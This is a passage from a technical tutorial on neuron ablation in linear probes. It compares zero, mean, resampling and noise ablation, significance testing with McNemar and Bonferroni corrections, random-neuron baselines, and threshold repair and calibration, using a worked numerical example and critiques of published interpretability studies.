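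Mean ablation of a linear probe therefore gives

$$s' = s - w_i(x_i - m_i)$$

Mean ablation changes the scores by 0 on average, so they don't drift towards either class. In the running example, without neuron 1, the label contributes 4.8 times $y$, and the noise has a variance of 9.6, or a standard deviation of 3.10. Mean ablation leaves the average scores for the two classes at 4.8 and −4.8, so accuracy is $\Phi(4.8/3.10) = \Phi(1.55)$, or 93.9%.

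Zero ablation also removes the constant 2.4 × 1. The average scores become 2.4 for positive examples and −7.2 for negative ones. Accuracy is $\Phi(0.77)$, or 78.1%, on the positives and $\Phi(2.32)$, or 99.0%, on the negatives, which averages to 88.5%.

| | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered probe | 97.5% | 0.997 |
| Neuron 1 set to its mean | 93.9% | 0.986 |
| Neuron 1 set to 0 | 88.5% | 0.986 |
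| One weak neuron set to its mean | 97.2% | 0.997 |
| One weak neuron set to 0 | 97.0% | 0.997 |

Zeroing neuron 1 lowers accuracy by 9.0 points, 3.6 from lost information and 5.4 from the shifted boundary. Without the weak neuron, the label contributes 7.36 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3.84, so mean ablation gives an accuracy of $\Phi(1.92)$, or 97.2%. Zeroing the weak neuron also lowers every score by 0.8, so accuracy is 95.6% on the positives and 98.3% on the negatives, or 97.0% overall.

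AUROC is the same for both methods because their scores differ only by the constant $w_i m_i$. So if a published result shows accuracy falling sharply when a neuron is set to 0 while AUROC hardly changes, most of the drop probably comes from a shifted decision boundary. Adding $w_i m_i$ to the intercept corrects the shift. With neuron 1 at 0, changing the intercept from −14.4 to −12 brings accuracy back to 93.9%.

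Setting a neuron to zero is the same as setting it to its mean when that mean is 0, as it is for every neuron after standardising. The phrase "we set the neuron to zero" is therefore ambiguous, because the neuron could have been zeroed before or after standardising. In the running example, zeroing neuron 1 before standardising gives 88.5% accuracy, and zeroing it afterwards gives 93.9%.

The difference between zeroing a neuron and setting it to its mean depends on how far that mean is from 0. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama found that most of the neurons they studied varied roughly symmetrically around 0, though a minority did not. Zero and mean ablation should give similar results for most of those neurons. The results can differ more for feed-forward units that pass through a ReLU, a function that turns negative values into 0, because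 any such unit that is ever active has a mean above 0.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses pairs of true and false statements that differ in one detail to place every possible replacement value for a neuron's activation on a single scale. On this scale, +1 is the neuron's normal activation for a statement, −1 is its activation for the opposite statement, and 0 is the midpoint. Zeroing a neuron sets the activation itself to 0, which can fall anywhere on the scale.

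The scale shows why zeroing neuron 1 affects positive examples most in the running example. The neuron averages 2.2 on positives and −0.2 on negatives. For a typical positive example, 0 therefore lies at −0.83 on the scale, which is almost the same as swapping in the other class's activation. For a typical negative example, it lies at +0.83, which is close to no change. Zeroing the neuron is therefore closer to giving every example a typical negative activation than to removing the neuron's evidence about the class.

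The same reasoning doesn't automatically apply to ablation inside a network. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that setting units of image networks to their mean did more damage than setting them to 0. One possible reason is that many units output 0 on most inputs, so later layers often receive 0 and rarely receive the mean. This explanation doesn't apply to a linear probe, which has no later layers. Zeroing a neuron can still leave the probe more accurate than mean ablation does, but only when the resulting shift happens to move the decision boundary to a better place.

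### Other replacement values

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value because it may not be a neutral state for the model. Researchers have tried several alternatives. The table shows how they affect accuracy in the running example, where the unaltered probe reaches 97.5%.

| What happens to the neuron | Neuron 1 | One weak neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Set to 0 | 88.5% | 97.0% |
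| Set to its mean | 93.9% | 97.2% |
| Set to the best constant | 93.9% | 97.2% |
| Replaced by its value on a random example | 83.1% | 96.9% |
| Replaced by its value on a random example of the other class | 68.8% | 96.4% |
| Noise with standard deviation 1 added | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| Noise with standard deviation 10 added | 62.4% | 80.6% |

Resampling replaces the neuron's value with its value on another example, which has the advantage of using only real activations. It lowers accuracy more than zeroing does here because half of the replacements come from the other class and push the probe's score toward the wrong answer. Accuracy stays at 97.5% when the donor belongs to the same class but falls to 68.8% when it belongs to the other class, for an average of 83.1%. Averaging the scores over many replacements for each example gives a result that approaches mean ablation, because the score is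 linear in $x_i$. *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (2025) removes inputs in a related way, by averaging a fitted model's predicted probabilities over the values the input takes, without refitting the model.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson explain why these methods disagree. They divide the damage from an ablation into two kinds. Deletion is the loss of information about the input, and spoofing occurs when the replacement value passes misleading information to the rest of the model. To minimize spoofing, they search for the constant that changes the model's predictions least, as measured by a loss function.

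No replacement chosen independently of the input can have a lower expected loss than the best constant. Using a random replacement means picking a constant at random for each example, so the expected loss is an average of the losses of those constants, and an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it.

Li and Janson tested components of GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences that the model had to complete with the right name. For the median component, the loss under the optimal constant was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation. Most of the apparent importance of these components therefore came from the choice of replacement. However, GPT-2 small has many nonlinear steps, and there are fewer ways for spoofing to affect a linear probe.

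In the running example, the best constant is the mean, but this depends on the classes being balanced. Suppose that 90% of the examples are positive and that the intercept rises to −12.2 to match. The probe's baseline accuracy is then 98.7%, and neuron 1 has a mean of 1.96, close to its average on positive examples. Setting the neuron to that mean lowers accuracy to 95.3%, while setting it to 1, the midpoint between the class averages, gives 96.9%. So about half of the 3.4-point drop under mean ablation again comes from a badly placed boundary. Mean ablation keeps the average score unchanged, but on unbalanced data this can still leave the boundary in the wrong place. Weighting the classes equally when computing the mean fixes this in the example.

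Pochinkov and colleagues ablated randomly chosen attention neurons to compare different values for replacing their activations. In Mistral 7B, an open language model, ablating half of the attention neurons reduced next-word accuracy from 60.1% to 49.7% with means, 48.0% with zeros and 51.3% with each neuron's most common value. Resampling reduced accuracy much further, to between 18% and 27%, but the replacement activations came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, so they may have been unusual for the neurons. In an image model, they found no significant difference between means, zeros and most common values.

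The choice of replacement value tends to affect the size of an effect more than its direction. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), removing a domain's own neurons hurt performance more than removing another domain's, whether the replacement was zero, the mean or the value on an alternative input. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the same component of GPT-2 small ranked first with zeros and with means, though the effects differed in size. The order of lower-ranked components is less stable. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), the quality score of a ranking based on single ablations ranged from 0.603 with zeros to 0.753 with means.

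Replacement methods also agree less when researchers replace more of the model. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that three methods agreed to within seven points when the researchers replaced a set of components, but differed by thirty points when they kept that set and replaced everything else.

### Noise and the ambiguity neurons

Unlike the other methods, adding noise keeps the neuron's original value as part of the new one. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) used this method to look for neurons that indicate whether a question is ambiguous. For example, "Who was president in 1989?" is ambiguous because it doesn't name a country.

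One study trained logistic regression probes on three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using activations averaged over all the tokens in a question. Each probe had 400 training and 1,000 test questions per class. The study added Gaussian noise to the $k$ neurons with the largest absolute probe weights and measured the frozen probe's accuracy, which fell sharply after very few neurons were perturbed. It identified one "ambiguity-encoding neuron" in Mistral 7B, one in Gemma 7B and three in Llama 3.1 8B, and found the same neurons on two separate question sets. It concluded that the signal is concentrated in these few neurons and not spread across the layer.

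The noise test can't support that conclusion. If $\varepsilon$ is the noise added to neuron $i$, the new score is

$$\tilde{s} = s + w_i\,\varepsilon$$

The neuron's own activation appears only in the original score $s$. The number of flipped predictions depends on the margins, the size of the noise and the neuron's weight. Two neurons with equal weights will cause the same expected drop in accuracy even if one tracks the label perfectly and the other is irrelevant. Since Zhang and colleagues had already ranked the neurons by weight, the top ones were bound to cause the largest drops.

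In the two-neuron probe from the discussion of raw weights, only zeroing neuron 1 lowered accuracy, even though its weight was 0.1 and neuron 2's was 2. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 misleadingly reverses this result. Noise on neuron 1 moves the scores by about 0.1, too little to flip any prediction, while noise on neuron 2 moves them by about 2, more than any margin, and lowers accuracy to 71%.

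The size of the noise also matters, and Zhang and colleagues don't state it. Enough noise on any neuron with a nonzero weight can bring a probe's accuracy close to chance, as the last row of the table above suggests. Noise on several neurons adds up. If each neuron receives noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise in the score has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$. Zhang and colleagues describe choosing the $k$ with the largest drop, which would normally favour the longest list they tried. Their lists have one and three neurons, so they probably chose the $k$ where accuracy fell most steeply.

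Their other evidence is better. New probes trained only on the selected neurons reached 88.6% to 96.9% accuracy, compared with 90.7% to 97.1% for probes that read the whole layer. The selected neurons also had the largest differences between class means among the 50 neurons with the highest weights, although raw differences depend on a neuron's units. It is hard to doubt that these neurons carry a strong signal. (It may not be a signal of ambiguity as such. The clear questions were often the ambiguous ones with details added, so a neuron that tracked the length of a question could pass the same tests.)

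A strong signal in one neuron doesn't rule out strong signals in others. In the running example, neuron 1 is three times as informative as any other, yet the probe still reaches 93.9% accuracy without it. To measure how much accuracy a probe loses without an ambiguity neuron, one would set that neuron to its mean, leave the rest unchanged and compare accuracy before and after. To find out whether the remaining neurons could make up the loss, one would refit the probe. In the running example they could not, because the noise is independent across neurons and the old weights are already the best ones for the remaining 15.

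## Deciding when a drop is large enough to matter

Ablating 20 neurons one at a time gives 20 accuracy drops, and few will be exactly 0. Some drops will reflect only which examples happened to be in the test set, and others will be real but tiny. A statistical test can help rule out chance, but the researcher still has to decide how large a drop must be to matter.

Whether a drop can be detected depends heavily on the size of the test set. In the running example, which has one strong neuron and 15 weak ones, setting a weak neuron to its mean lowers the probe's true accuracy by 0.25 points. On 1,000 test examples, this should break about 6 predictions and correct about 4, a difference that chance could easily produce. On 12,500 examples, a significance test at the usual 5% level would detect the same drop about four times out of five. Almost any neuron with a nonzero weight has some effect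 on accuracy, so with a large enough test set, nearly all of these effects will be statistically significant.

### Setting the threshold in advance

A researcher who sees the accuracy drops before choosing a threshold can set it just below the drop for whichever neuron looks interesting. It is safer to write down the threshold, the replacement value, the performance measure and the number of neurons before running the test.

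One percentage point is a common-sense threshold, but only a convention. A fall from 99% to 98% accuracy doubles a probe's errors, while a fall from 70% to 69% raises them by a thirtieth. The number of neurons also matters. Suppose a probe has 97.5% accuracy on two balanced classes, which is 47.5 points above chance. If all its neurons contributed equally and the losses from removing them simply added up, each neuron would account for about 3 points in a probe with 16 neurons and about 0.06 points in one with 768. Real losses don't add up like this, but a one-point drop is clearly more remarkable in the larger probe.

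A researcher could instead set the threshold at, say, 5% of the probe's advantage over guessing. This threshold transfers better between probes, though the 5% is just as arbitrary.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) set a cut-off before removing neurons from a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, as it answered two-choice questions about capital cities. A set of neurons would count as effective if removing it cut the model's margin, the difference between its scores for the right and wrong answers, by at least half. None of the 4,096 subsets of the 12 selected neurons met this cut-off. Yavuz then switched to cut-offs of 30%, 50% and 70% of the effect of removing all 12, and disclosed the change. The new cut-offs can be used to compare subsets, but they can't show that the full group has little effect, because the full group always passes.

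For interactions between neurons, Yavuz required an effect at least 5% as large as the whole group's and at least three times the measurement noise, but neither threshold is in points of accuracy. Chen and colleagues set no numerical cut-off. They selected the weights whose removal lowered accuracy the most, which always yields some "important" weights, even if none matters much. The cut-offs that Cavus and colleagues proposed for hallucination neurons concern how stable and distinctive a list of neurons is, not how much those neurons contribute to accuracy.

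Repeating an analysis at several cut-offs shows how much the conclusion depends on which one is used. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* varied the share of top-ranked neurons that it ablated. Removing a domain's own neurons always did more damage than removing another domain's, but the ratio between the two ranged from 2.6 to 12.9.

### Testing one drop

The probe classifies the same examples before and after ablation, so the test should compare the results example by example. Let $b$ be the number of predictions that go from right to wrong, $c$ the number that go from wrong to right, and $N$ the number of test examples. The drop is $(b-c)/N$, and its standard error is

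$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

Suppose that on 1,000 examples, 14 predictions go from right to wrong and 4 go from wrong to right. The drop is 1.0 point, and the standard error is $\sqrt{17.9}/1000$, or 0.42 points. If the probe's accuracy is near 95%, treating the two accuracies as coming from separate test sets would give a standard error of about 1.0 point, too large to distinguish the drop from noise.

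The exact McNemar test uses only the 18 predictions that changed. If the ablation has no effect on accuracy, each change is equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The probability of 4 or fewer heads in 18 tosses is 4,048/262,144, or 0.015. Doubling this probability to allow for an effect in either direction gives a p-value of 0.03.

The same one-point drop can be strong evidence or almost none:

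| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Drop | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| 14 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| 60 | 50 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 0.39 |

Readers can't work out which row applies from the accuracies alone, so researchers should publish both counts.

On 200 examples, one flipped prediction changes accuracy by half a point. A one-point drop could be two broken predictions and no corrected ones, which has a p-value of 0.5. Larger effects can still show up in a test this small. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) reports results on 198 questions for a system controlled by a probe. When the researchers reduced the probe to its top ten neurons and then removed one of those, the number of correct answers fell from 117 to 102, or 7.6 points.

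### Testing many neurons

If a researcher tests 20 neurons that have no effect, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 64% when the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each neuron needs a p-value below 0.0025. The drop with a p-value of 0.03 fails by a wide margin. With 18 changed predictions, at least 16 would have to go from right to wrong for the drop to pass.

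The correction for multiple tests has to count every neuron the researcher examined on the test set. If the 20 neurons are the top of a ranking of 768 made on the same examples, the correction should be for 768 tests.

The next table shows the smallest accuracy drop that can be significant in a McNemar test at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction. These minimums apply in the most favourable case, where ablation makes some correct predictions wrong and corrects none.

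| Neurons tested | Broken predictions needed | Drop on 200 examples | Drop on 1,000 | Drop on 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 10 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 768 | 15 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 9,216 | 19 | 9.5 | 1.9 | 0.19 |

With 200 examples and 20 neurons, then, a one-point threshold is meaningless, because no drop under 5 points can pass.

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm, which is strict for a long list of neurons. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the neurons that pass and suits a first screening better. *NeuCEPT* (2022), an earlier method for finding critical neurons, used knockoffs, which are synthetic variables that reproduce the correlations of the real ones but carry no extra information about the outcome. The paper reports running the procedure 50 times for more stable results,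 although one run would have been enough in principle.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example of testing without a correction for multiple comparisons. The title refers to an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond. The paper describes a similar test on a BERT model with random weights. Across 300 film-review sentences, some components of the model's activations correlated with sentiment at the 5% level. According to the paper, these correlations probably would not survive a correction.

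A probe trained on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't solve this problem, because even a random network can pass on some information about its input words. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised network and comparing the results.

### Comparing with random neurons

A small p-value shows that removing a neuron changed accuracy, but removing some other neuron might have changed it just as much. In MedGemma, for example, suppressing the hallucination neurons changed accuracy with a p-value of 0.026, yet suppressing random neurons changed it more.

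The random-neuron baseline applies the same ablation to neurons chosen at random. It is fair only if ablating those neurons could lower accuracy by a similar amount. A neuron that hardly varies can't move a probe's score much, so a researcher should draw random neurons with similar variance from the same layer. L1 probes need extra care because most random neurons will have a weight of 0, which makes any neuron with a nonzero weight look important by comparison.

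A researcher testing single neurons in a linear probe has little reason to sample, because measuring the accuracy drop for all 768 neurons in a layer takes little compute. The researcher can then see where the selected neuron's drop falls among those of neurons with similar variance.

Groups of neurons do require sampling, and the number of draws limits how small the p-value can be. If ablating a selected group lowers accuracy more than ablating any of $R$ random groups, its p-value is $1/(R+1)$. With 20 draws that is 0.048, and passing a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests at the 0.05 level requires at least 399 draws.

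The average of the random draws can also mislead. *Calibrated concept profiles* compared neurons linked to elements of the Python language with 200 random sets of the same size. A few of the random sets did far more damage than the rest, so the study counted how often the selected neurons did more damage than the random average instead of measuring effects in standard deviations. They did so for 14 of 16 elements at the end of training.

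Different controls rule out different explanations. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reports that removing a small set of "keystone" neurons made language models collapse. Removing random neurons from the same type of component did only limited damage. Removing neurons with unusually large weights did more damage but did not reproduce the collapse, so large weights alone don't explain the collapse.

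*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) used a control within each example. The model was solving a number puzzle in which two cells each had only one possible digit. Ablating the neurons tied to one cell lowered the score of its correct digit by 11.4 and raised the score for the other cell by 0.66. General damage to the model would probably have lowered both scores.

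Comparing the selected neurons with random ones doesn't show whether the replacement value was badly chosen. In Yavuz's experiment with capital cities, setting the 12 selected neurons to 0 cut the margin by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values on other questions also had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly constant, typically deviating by 0.12 from an average whose size was about 2.5. Zeroing them removed a constant that the model relied on, and there was no evidence that it removed information about a particular city.

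### Repeating the test

The standard error above treats the probe as fixed. Training it on other examples might give a different result, so researchers repeat the whole procedure with different random seeds and different divisions of the data, called folds. Blicharz and Grunwald used five folds and three seeds, selected neurons again from each training set, and drew 20 random subsets for comparison. The drops were close to zero for five of their six text generators.

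The 15 runs are not independent, because the training sets overlap and each seed reuses the same texts. Dividing the spread of the results by $\sqrt{15}$ would therefore exaggerate their precision.

Ranking and testing neurons on the same data introduces a bias that repetition doesn't remove. In the running example, each weak neuron has a true drop of 0.25 points, and the standard error on 1,000 examples is about 0.32. If the errors were independent, the largest of the 15 measured drops would average about 0.8 points. A researcher who reported that neuron's drop from the same test would overstate it by a factor of about three.

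### Choosing how many neurons to mask

Random neurons can also help a researcher decide how many neurons to study. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) used them this way in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, which studies whether a language model's ratings of texts agree better with human ratings when the prompt describes the rater's age, race or other attributes. They wanted to know which neurons the model used for this.

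One study masked the $k$ neurons with the largest activations in each layer of Llama-3.2-3B, for eight values of $k$ from 5 to 100, and compared this with masking $k$ random neurons. It measured agreement with human ratings of toxicity and sentiment, and accuracy on ARC, an unrelated set of science questions. At $k=10$, masking the selected neurons reduced agreement but barely affected ARC accuracy, and random masking had little effect on either. From $k=30$ upwards, even random masking substantially lowered ARC accuracy. The rest of the study used $k=10$.

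The unrelated task helps separate damage to one ability from damage to the whole model. The evidence that the ten neurons per layer are specific to the task is weaker. Kamruzzaman and colleagues call the loss of agreement significant but name no statistical test and don't give the number of random draws. They also selected the neurons with the largest activations, so masking them changes the model's computation more than masking typical neurons would, whatever they encode. A fairer baseline would use random neurons with similarly large activations. Finally, they applied $k=10$ to five models after testing it on one.

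### When accuracy hides the damage

As the version of the running example with 60 weak neurons showed, ablation can weaken a confident probe while changing very few predictions. AUROC detects changes in how the probe ranks examples, and two further measures detect changes in its confidence:

- Log-loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. It rises when the probe becomes less confident in right answers or more confident in wrong ones.
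- The mean signed margin is the average score, counted as positive on the correct side of the boundary and negative on the wrong side.

The table shows the effect of setting neuron 1 to its mean in the running example and in the more confident version with 60 weak neurons.

| Measure | 15 weak neurons | 60 weak neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.5% → 93.9% | 99.96% → 99.90% |
| AUROC | 0.997 → 0.986 | 1.000 → 1.000 |
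| Log-loss | 0.066 → 0.152 | 0.0013 → 0.0028 |
| Mean signed margin | 7.68 → 4.80 | 22.08 → 19.20 |

In the confident probe, accuracy and AUROC hardly change, but log-loss more than doubles. *Calibrated concept profiles* found a similar ceiling in real probes, where AUROC was no better than accuracy at distinguishing between concepts.

The mean margin is by far the most sensitive measure. Detecting a weak neuron's effect on accuracy four times out of five takes about 12,500 examples, compared with about 50 for its effect on the margin. But being easier to detect doesn't make the neuron more important. With balanced classes and mean ablation, the change in the mean margin equals the neuron's weight times half the difference between its class means, whether or not other neurons could compensate for its removal. The change also depends on the scale of the weights, so researchers should report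 it as a share of the original margin.

A few confident mistakes can dominate the average log-loss. A shifted boundary can also raise log-loss without any loss of information, and comparing log-loss with AUROC helps detect such a shift.

Overall accuracy can also hide damage to one class. Barrett and colleagues note that ablating most single neurons barely affects an image network's overall accuracy, but that some neurons are critical for individual classes. For a two-class probe, reporting accuracy separately on positive and negative examples is enough to reveal such damage.

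With so many measures available, one will often show an effect by chance. A researcher should choose one measure in advance to decide the outcome and use the others to interpret it.

### A rule with three outcomes

The rule needs a threshold fixed in advance and a confidence interval for each neuron's drop. The interval is the drop plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. The multiple is 1.96 for a single neuron at the 5% level and 3.02 with a Bonferroni correction for 20 neurons.

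- Call the neuron clearly important if the whole interval lies above the threshold and the drop is larger than that of at least 95% of matched random neurons.
- Report no detectable effect if the whole interval lies below the threshold. This means no effect large enough to matter when the other neurons stay in place. A smaller effect may be real, so the report should still give the interval.
- Call the neuron undecided in every other case.

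The table applies the rule with a threshold of one point. The first three rows use typical counts from the running example, corrected for its 16 neurons. The last row uses the earlier drop of 1.0 point, corrected for 20 neurons.

| Neuron | Examples | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Drop | Interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1,000 | 44 | 8 | 3.6 | 1.5 to 5.7 | clearly important |
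| A weak neuron | 1,000 | 6 | 4 | 0.2 | −0.7 to 1.1 | undecided |
| A weak neuron | 2,000 | 13 | 8 | 0.25 | −0.4 to 0.9 | no detectable effect |
| The earlier example | 1,000 | 14 | 4 | 1.0 | −0.3 to 2.3 | undecided |

A measured drop equal to the threshold is undecided, however large the test set. In the last row, about 6,500 examples would narrow the interval to half a point on either side, but this would show whether the drop is above or below the threshold only if the true drop were far from one point.

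The interval formula is unreliable when very few predictions change. If none change, the standard error is 0 and the interval has no width, which wrongly suggests certainty. For a single neuron, an exact calculation shows that zero changes in 1,000 examples is still compatible, at the 95% level, with ablation changing up to 0.3% of predictions.

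## Keeping only one neuron: good ranking, wrong decision boundary

The opposite of removing one neuron is to keep it and remove all the others. When this is done, the probe often puts nearly all the examples in the same class and does no better than guessing, even though the neuron ranks them well.

### Three versions of the test

A researcher can take the other neurons away in three ways:

- Set them all to 0 and score the examples with the frozen probe. The score is $b + w_i x_i$.
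- Set each of them to its mean and score the examples with the frozen probe. The score is $b + \sum_{j \neq i} w_j m_j + w_i x_i$.
- Discard them and train a new logistic regression on neuron $i$ alone, with its own weight and intercept.

The table applies all three to the running example, in which one strong neuron and 15 weak ones each average 1 and the full probe is 97.5% accurate.

| The other 15 neurons | Score when neuron 1 is kept | Neuron 1: AUROC | Neuron 1: accuracy | A weak neuron: AUROC | A weak neuron: accuracy |
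|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to 0 | $-14.4 + 2.4x_1$ | 0.955 | 50.0% | 0.714 | 50.0% |
| Set to their means | $-2.4 + 2.4x_1$ | 0.955 | 88.5% | 0.714 | 65.5% |
| Discarded, new probe | $-2.4 + 2.4x_1$ | 0.955 | 88.5% | 0.714 | 65.5% |

Neuron 1 averages 2.2 on positive examples and −0.2 on negative ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. The difference between its values on a random positive and a random negative example therefore averages 2.4 and has a standard deviation of 1.41, so the AUROC is $\Phi(1.70) = 0.955$. Each of the three scores equals $2.4x_1$ plus a constant, so they all have this AUROC.

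The new probe matches the mean-ablated frozen probe only because the noise in this example is independent across neurons. When neurons share noise, a neuron's weight in the full probe can have the wrong sign for using that neuron alone. Let $x_1 = 2y + n$ and $x_2 = y + n$, where the label $y$ and the disturbance $n$ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The probe $s = -0.5 + x_1 - x_2$ is always right. The neuron $x_2$ tends to be higher on positive examples, but its weight is −1 because the probe uses it to cancel the disturbance. Keeping only $x_2$ in the frozen probe gives an AUROC of 0.125, while a new probe trained on $x_2$ gives it a positive weight and reaches 0.875.

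A neuron's standalone performance can far exceed its marginal importance. Neuron 1 alone is 38.5 points above chance, but setting it to its mean lowers the full probe's accuracy by only 3.6 points. A weak neuron alone is 15.5 points above chance, and removing it lowers accuracy by 0.25 points. The 16 standalone figures add up to about 270 points and the 16 accuracy drops to about 7. The full probe is 47.5 points above chance, so neither test divides its accuracy among its neurons.

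### Why the boundary is in the wrong place

The intercept of −14.4 offsets the combined average contribution of all 16 neurons. When the other 15 are set to 0, neuron 1 contributes 2.4 on average and the intercept still subtracts 14.4, so the average score is −12. The probe now predicts positive only when $x_1$ exceeds 14.4/2.4 = 6. Only about 7 in 100,000 positive examples have a value that high, so the probe classifies nearly every example as negative.

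More generally, setting the other neurons to 0 puts the boundary at $x_i = -b/w_i$. If neuron $i$ never reaches that value, the probe predicts the same class for every example, and the sign of the intercept $b$ determines which class. Neuron 1 has a positive weight, so it raises the score whenever it is active, even if the probe predicts negative for every example.

Setting the other neurons to their means corrects the boundary in the running example because the classes are balanced. It works less well in the unbalanced version, where 90% of examples are positive and the intercept is −12.2. Each of the 15 weak neurons has a mean of 1.32 there, close to its average on positive examples, so using the means shifts every score towards the positive class. With only neuron 1 kept, the score is $3.64 + 2.4x_1$, which puts the boundary at −1.5 and misclassifies 91% of the negative examples. Accuracy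 is 90.9%, barely better than the 90% from labelling every example positive, while a new one-variable probe reaches 94.6%.

Standardising the neurons before training removes the difference between the two frozen versions, but it does nothing about unbalanced classes.

### Repairing the threshold on held-out data

If the neuron ranks examples well, moving the threshold restores most of its accuracy. With the other neurons set to 0, neuron 1's scores average −9.12 on positive examples and −14.88 on negative ones. Moving the threshold from 0 to −12, halfway between these averages, raises accuracy from 50.0% to 88.5%.

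The researcher has to choose the new threshold on examples that are not in the test set:

1. Score a separate validation set with only the chosen neuron kept.
2. Pick the threshold that does best on it by a rule fixed in advance.
3. Apply that threshold once to the test set.

*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) applies this procedure to brain scan classifiers. It maximises Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate.

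Estimating one threshold takes little data. In the running example, placing it halfway between the averages of just ten positive and ten negative examples would lower accuracy by about 0.6 points compared with the ideal position. So there is little reason to choose it on the test set, which would make the neuron look better than it is. Other choices made on test examples have the same effect. For example, in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) chose which layer of a language model to probe by comparing AUROCs on 120 held-out prompts. The AUROC they report for that layer, 0.814, comes from the same prompts and may be slightly too high.

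The choice of rule can matter more than the amount of data. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* derives three thresholds from scores on examples left out of each round of training. One maximises Youden's J, one is the 99th percentile of the negative examples' scores, and one is 0.7 times the Youden threshold. Here is what each would do to a new one-variable probe trained on neuron 1, with the multiplication applied to its probabilities:

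| Rule | Threshold on $x_1$ | Positives caught | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum Youden's J | 1.00 | 88.5% | 11.5% | 88.5% |
| 99th percentile of negatives | 2.13 | 52.9% | 1.0% | 76.0% |
| 0.7 × Youden threshold | 0.74 | 92.8% | 17.3% | 87.7% |

The 99th-percentile threshold suits a monitor that must rarely raise a false alarm, but its 76.0% accuracy understates how well the neuron can separate the classes. Youden's J weights both classes equally, so it maximises accuracy only when the classes are balanced. When 90% of the examples are positive, the threshold stays at 1 and accuracy stays at 88.5%, below the 90% from always guessing positive.

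Accuracies are hard to compare when their thresholds were set by different rules. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) scores its probes at a fixed threshold of 0.5 but gives most rival methods the threshold that maximises Youden's J. This probably doesn't undermine its conclusion, since the probes did better even though the difference favours the rival methods. In a keep-one test, the bias could easily favour the selected neuron instead, for instance if a researcher adjusted the threshold for that neuron but not for the random neurons in the baseline.

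### Accurate decisions and calibrated probabilities

A probe is calibrated if its probabilities match how often examples are positive. For example, about 80% of the examples it gives an 80% probability of being positive should be positive. Moving the threshold can correct the probe's decisions without calibrating its probabilities.

Suppose neuron 1 is one of ten identical copies, and an L2 penalty has split its weight of 2.4 into ten weights of 0.24. Keeping one copy and repairing the threshold gives the score $0.24(x_1 - 1)$, which still has an AUROC of 0.955 and an accuracy of 88.5%. But an example with $x_1 = 2.2$, the typical value for positive examples, gets a probability of only 57%, although 95% of the examples with that value are positive. The slope is ten times too shallow because the other nine copies no longer contribute to the score.

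Correcting the slope takes a second fitted number. Platt scaling, a standard method, chooses $a$ and $c$ to fit the probability $1/(1+e^{-(as+c)})$ to held-out examples. When the score $s$ depends on only one neuron, this is the same as training a new one-variable logistic regression on that neuron. The new probe in the keep-one test can therefore correct only the slope, including its sign, and the position of the boundary, and it can't extract extra information from the neuron.

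Published results show that a probe can rank examples well and still be poorly calibrated. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports probes with AUROCs near 1.0 at most layers of four language models. In the lower layers, the same probes had high expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Calibration also seems more sensitive than ranking to how researchers train the probe. *PRISM* (2026), a comparison of models that read images of diseased tissue, varied the strength of the L2 penalty. The models' order by AUROC stayed much the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.82. However, a pattern in how closely calibration followed AUROC was pronounced at only one penalty strength and reversed under stronger penalties.

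AUROC and accuracy at a corrected threshold are usually enough for a keep-one test. Calibration matters if someone plans to use the probabilities or the researcher compares neurons by log-loss.

### The sentiment neuron and one-neuron sparse probes

The best-known example of keeping one neuron is the "sentiment neuron". In 2017, Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever at OpenAI trained a language model on 82 million Amazon reviews and found that one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. They fitted a threshold to that unit alone and correctly classified about 92% of a standard set of film reviews, within one point of a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

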